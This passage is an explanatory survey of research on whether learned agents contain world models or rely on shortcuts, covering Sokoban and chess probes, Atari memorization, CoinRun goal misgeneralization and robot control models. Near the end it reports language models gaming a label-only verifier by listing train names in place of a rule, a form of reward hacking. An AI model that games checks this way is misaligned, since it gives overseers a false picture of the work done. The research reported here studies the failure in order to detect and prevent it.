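Training without a world model doesn't guarantee a heuristic policy. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent learned from rewards, without a built-in world model or search procedure, although its network repeats its computation three times before each move.

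The researchers trained probes with only 160 parameters to read two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes predicted its later behaviour better.

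They then built levels with a short route and a long one and changed the internal plan to favour the long route. This worked in 90% to 99% of cases for the agent's own path, depending on the layer changed, and in 56% to 81% for a box's path. Random changes of similar size worked in about 30% of cases for the agent's path and 4% to 32% for a box's.

There is strong evidence that the agent uses plans, but the evidence that it compares alternatives, as a search-based policy must, comes mainly from examples of plans changing. If it does search, it has to store only the effects of moves and a way of planning, because it sees every wall and box at each step. The rules of Sokoban are short, so the capacity needed to store a world model would be a weak reason for training to produce an agent that doesn't search.

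*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) reports something similar in a Leela Chess Zero network that had no external search. The researchers chose tactical puzzles with one clearly best line of play because simple rules would probably fail on them. The network represented the best future moves internally, and interfering with those representations changed its choice of move in some positions. The researchers tested only one line of play per position, so they did not show that the network compares several.

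Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that a Leela network processes information about several lines of play and about positions up to seven moves ahead. The extent of this look-ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that learned preferences can override it. The network therefore seems to combine stored knowledge of consequences with some calculation.

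### Language models and the text they read

Early tests found that large language models could give good answers despite having inconsistent world models. In the 2024 study by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues after each set, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 on this test.

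*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks at the mechanism in Gemma 2 2B, Code Llama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B, all released by 2024. The models received short texts that listed the contents of seven boxes, described objects being added, removed or moved, and ended with a question about one box.

Code Llama appears to collect the relevant facts from the text only when it reaches the question, rather than updating a full record of the boxes as it reads. With a full record, a probe at the end of the text should be able to find every object. Probes for the location of any mentioned object were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the question were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

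Like the wall-follower, which looks at the walls instead of remembering them, the model can look back at the text, so it doesn't need a complete record of the state. It must still encode what adding and removing do, and its encoding of removal is only approximately right. When an object is removed from one box, the model marks it in a way that suppresses its name for every box. Tang and colleagues used this flaw to predict new kinds of error, then confirmed that the models made them.

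Other models do store some information about state. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) describes a model that reasons about mazes in text with all the coordinates hidden. Probes could recover the missing coordinates from the model's internal activity. Like the Othello board, the coordinates describe the current state, and the maze itself is part of the input.

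### Facts without sizes

None of these studies measures how many bits a network uses to store its environment, and parameter counts are a very loose substitute. Storing the Manhattan map takes eight bits per intersection to record which of eight directions have a street, and about 12 bits per street to identify the intersection at its far end, for a total of roughly 156,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes. At one byte per parameter, the random-walk network takes up 1.5 gigabytes, about 75,000 times as much.

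Most of that space can't be necessary for the map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used a network with 88 million parameters for the same task, about one-seventeenth the size. In networks with this smaller design, Beckmann and colleagues' probes reliably identified 99.7% of intersections and recovered 82% of streets. When training also required the network to predict its own next internal state, the probes recovered 95% of streets, more than in the largest network.

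Beckmann and colleagues measure how compactly the large network represents intersections. Of the 1,600 dimensions of its internal activity, 244 contain 90% of the variation between intersections. This describes how many dimensions the network uses to represent a position while it runs, not how many bits in its weights encode the streets.

Compressing the weights until performance dropped would give an upper limit on the length of the whole policy. Measuring the map's share of that length would be harder, because the same weights may also help track position and choose a direction. Testing the cancellation argument would require two networks with the same behaviour, one that searches and one that doesn't, and none of these studies includes such a pair.

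## Shortcuts that hold only in training

The taxi network that failed when random turns forced it off the shortest paths had apparently learned a shortcut, a rule that works because of a regularity in training that may not hold elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a shortcut by splitting a predictor's input into a core feature and a spurious one. During training, the spurious feature carries information about the right answer that the core feature lacks. That information disappears after deployment, so a predictor that relies on the spurious feature will make mistakes.

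Suppose training always starts the maze agent in the same cell, 60 moves from the exit. The agent can store those moves as a 120-bit list and follow it without observing anything. The one-exit table takes 800 bits, and the map of a loop-free maze takes about 620. All three earn full reward in training, but the list contains only one route and is useless from almost any other starting cell.

### Memorized moves in Atari games

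The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games for testing learning algorithms, originally allowed the same shortcut. Each game started in the same state, and the same actions always had the same results. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this. It records every sequence of actions it has tried and repeats the best one, occasionally taking a random action to look for improvements. In an earlier evaluation, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

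To defeat memorization, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. At each step, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They trained the Brute with and without sticky actions, and did the same with DQN, a neural network that chooses actions from the screen image. The average scores at the end of training were:

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
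|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's scores hardly changed. In the maze, if the 60-move route had 30 turns, the chance of making them all on time would be 0.75³⁰, or less than one in 5,000. The one-exit table would still work, because the agent looks up its new cell after every slip. To do well under sticky actions, a policy therefore has to respond to its situation, but it doesn't have to contain a world model.

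### The moved coin

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for collecting a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

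An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it often. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

To find out what the agents had learned instead, Langosco and colleagues let them pass through the wall at the end of the level. An agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not the coin was there. It had therefore learned to expect reward near the wall, while the part that chooses actions had learned a different shortcut, which was to move right.

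Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, and higher percentages helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could collect coins anywhere. The shortcut was harder to remove in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner, then repeated the training with the cheese spread over a larger region around that corner. The agents still relied on the cheese's usual location until the region was quite large.

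The shortcut an agent learns also depends on its network and training history. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), shape usually mattered more than colour across more than 100 training sequences in small mazes. Agents that learned to seek one object and then another also kept some preference for features of the first.

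These agents leave out less about the environment than the Atari sequences do. "Move right" omits the connection between the coin and the reward, but the CoinRun agent can still get past lava and monsters in new levels. Its shortcut mainly replaces the goal, which is usually a small part of a searcher's program. CoinRun is therefore weaker evidence against the cancellation argument than the Brute, whose memorized moves also replace general knowledge of how the game works.

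### How many levels agents need

An agent can also memorize individual levels. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on different numbers of levels and tested them on new levels. They used CoinRun with the coin in its usual place, and random mazes in which the agent saw only nearby cells. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

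| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, new | Mazes, training | Mazes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |

Agents had to train on thousands of CoinRun levels, or tens of thousands of mazes, before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. This fits the idea that a memorized solution gets longer with every level, while a general rule stays the same length. The network's design also matters, since a simpler network trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels solved only 87.6% of new ones.

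Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the tests to 16 games, some of which required as many as 10,000 training levels. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, and these agents became competent on the first several levels, but tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

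Training on many levels doesn't remove every shortcut. The agent that ignored the moved coin had trained on 100,000 levels, but the coin was at the right-hand end of all of them. To remove a particular shortcut, training has to include enough episodes in which the shortcut fails.

### When the shortcut stops being shorter

We can estimate how many exceptions are enough by comparing two descriptions of the right behaviour in every training episode. One contains a richer model that costs 10,000 extra bits and has no exceptions. The other contains the shortcut and a list of corrections. If a share p of N episodes break the shortcut, marking them takes about N × H(p) bits, where

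H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose there are 100,000 episodes, and each correction takes 2 bits, enough to choose among four actions. The cost of the shortcut's exceptions is then:

| Share of exceptions | Marking them | Correcting them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,140 bits | 200 bits | 1,340 bits |
| 0.5% | 4,540 bits | 1,000 bits | 5,540 bits |
| 1% | 8,080 bits | 2,000 bits | 10,080 bits |
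| 2% | 14,140 bits | 4,000 bits | 18,140 bits |

At 1%, the descriptions of the shortcut and the model are about the same length. The shortcut's description is shorter than the model's below 1% and longer above it. Most of the length comes from identifying the exceptions rather than correcting them.

The break-even share also depends on the amount of training, falling from about 17% with 10,000 episodes to 0.07% with a million. The number of exceptions changes much less, from about 1,700 to 720. The 10,000 bits are only an illustration, so it is a coincidence that the break-even share is close to the 2% in the CoinRun experiment.

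This is the trade-off in Marty and colleagues' account of learning as compression. At 1%, the model saves about 0.1 bits per episode, so after 100,000 episodes the savings equal its 10,000 bits. Marty and colleagues also point out that more data can eventually do harm, by making it worthwhile to learn complicated cues specific to the training environments. In their benchmark of handwritten digit images, such a cue is a watermark from a large bank of random patterns.

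A policy doesn't have to correct the exceptions if training tolerates a few failures. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider training that stops when the average reward is within ε of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that a policy with the wrong goal can survive this training if at most a fraction ε of the training levels can expose it.

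Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training with an adversary that picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If the agent ignores the cheese in a maze, the adversary moves the cheese away from its usual place, which raises the share of training levels where the shortcut fails. They prove that the ideal version of this method prevents the failure. In their experiments, existing approximations were more robust than ordinary training but still failed in some cases.

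Description length only partly explains which rule a network learns. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that networks with many spare parameters may memorize the exceptions even when they could learn the relevant features. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), networks also rely more on features that are easy to extract, and this bias is stronger in deeper networks.

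*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a problem in which the right answer depends on whether two inputs differ. If a simpler feature usually matches the answer, gradient descent learns that feature first, and an amount of data that would otherwise be enough to learn the true rule is no longer enough. Both rules would be very short as ordinary programs, so they differ mainly in how easily training finds them.

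### Robots and language models

Similar shortcuts appear in vision-language-action models, which control robots using camera images and written instructions. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks in which the test tasks are almost identical to the training tasks. When the researchers moved objects or changed the tasks slightly, the success rate often fell to zero. The robot arm still reached for an object's usual place after they removed the object, and it still carried out the familiar task when they replaced the instruction with random letters.

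*APT* (2026) explains why training barely penalizes a model for ignoring its instructions. If the scene almost always determines the instruction, a policy that sees only the scene does nearly as well as one that also sees the instruction. Let ε be the average number of bits needed to specify the instruction once the scene is known. Ignoring the instruction adds at most ε bits per example to the training loss. With 100,000 examples and ε = 0.01, learning to follow instructions could reduce the total loss by at most 1,000 bits, so it would be worthwhile only if it added less than that to the policy's length.

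In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six models they tested almost always went to the object's old place. The sixth, π0.5, usually did so too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

π0.5's attention followed the object to its new position. Zhang and colleagues then blocked two routes by which the instruction affects the arm. Under a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. This fell to 0 when they blocked the instruction from reaching the image-processing part. Blocking it instead from directly reaching the part that chooses actions raised the count to 64, and the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes in the original scenes.

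π0.5 therefore contains both a way of finding the object and a shortcut that often overrides it. Storing both can't be shorter than storing only the general method, if that method would work everywhere. But the model had already acquired much of its ability to find objects from earlier training on images and text, so the robot training didn't have to add it from nothing.

Language models can take shortcuts in reasoning tasks too. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a short logical rule that separated eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car." Models in the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3 sometimes listed the eastbound trains by name instead, and a checker that tested only the labels accepted these lists. A second checker exposed them by renaming the trains, which doesn't affect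 a real rule.

GPT-5-mini produced no such lists at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models, 458 of the 498 lists came from the harder half of the tasks. Models that had not been trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers produced none. Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model with different checkers. The copy whose checker tested only the labels used lists more and more as training went on, but the copy whose checker renamed the trains did not.

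A list of ten trains is longer than a rule about red cars, so these models sometimes chose the longer description. Making a list requires no search for a pattern, which may be why lists were more common on hard tasks.

### What counts as competent

A defender of the cancellation argument can reply that it applies only to competent policies, and that an agent relying on a shortcut isn't competent. An agent that runs past the coin, for example, is failing at its task.

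This reply saves the argument, but only by defining competence over a range of environments. In its training levels, the CoinRun agent collects almost every coin and does no worse than an agent that looks for the coin. It counts as incompetent only if we include levels with the coin elsewhere. The information a policy must store therefore depends on which environments we include. The list of 60 moves is enough for one starting cell, but an agent that may start anywhere needs something like the one-exit table. If the destination can also change, the agent's policy must contain enough information to work out the map.

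The right range of conditions depends on the job. A factory robot that always picks up the same part from the same place can be fully competent with a memorized movement. Widening the range until only policies with world models pass would risk making the argument true by definition. Richens and colleagues' many-goals theorem avoids this by defining competence in terms of success rates and then deriving the world model.

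A policy doesn't always need to store more facts to work in a wider range of environments. The wall-follower and the optical rule for catching a ball both work in many environments because they use information sensed during the task.

### Agents that adapt to every local change

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment. A causal model records which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities. An agent can therefore use it to predict what will happen if someone changes a variable from outside, which it generally can't do from correlations alone.

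The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a score. The theorem covers local changes, which alter a variable in a way that depends only on its own value. For example, a local change might fix a variable at one value or move an object by a set distance. A mixture of changes applies each one with a stated probability. The agent is told what has changed but cannot practise in the new conditions.

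The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose a doctor has to label a patient as ill or healthy without an examination, and scores a point for being right. We tell the doctor that, with probability q, somebody has given the patient the disease, and that otherwise nothing has changed. If the usual probability of disease is y, the new probability is q + (1 − q)y. An optimal doctor switches from "healthy" to "ill" when this reaches one half, so if the switch comes at q = 0.375, y must be 0.2.

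We can then tell the doctor that the patient has also received an infection, and repeat the questions. If the doctor now switches at q = 1/6, the probability of disease with the infection is 0.4. We can therefore infer from the doctor's decisions that the infection doubles the risk.

For an optimal agent, this approach recovers the complete causal model of every variable that affects the score. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to its shortfall in score, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes. Because the model can be recovered from the policy, K(M|π) in the chain rule is close to zero, provided that π includes the agent's response to every change. A heuristic policy with the same robustness must therefore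 contain the information in the model.

The main assumptions are:

- **The decision doesn't affect the environment.** This covers diagnosis and prediction, but not mazes or video games. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended to them, and the later many-goals theorem does cover agents whose actions change the state.
- **The best decision depends on the environment.** The theorem therefore doesn't apply to cases like the single-machine queue, where one rule is best for every arrival pattern.
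- **The agent copes with all mixtures of local changes.** These include changes to variables that it can't observe.
- **The environment isn't finely balanced.** The theorem holds for almost all environments, but there are exceptions. For example, a variable might affect only how widely the score varies and not its average, so it would never affect the best decision.

Telling the agent what has changed makes its task easier, so an agent that could adapt without being told would also need the causal model.

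The requirement to cope with every local change is far stronger than anything the experiments in this section test. Moving the coin in CoinRun changes only one variable. An agent that adapts to this has to respond to the coin's position, but it could still rely on shortcuts about gravity or how monsters move. Richens and Everitt expect an agent robust to fewer changes to reveal some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.
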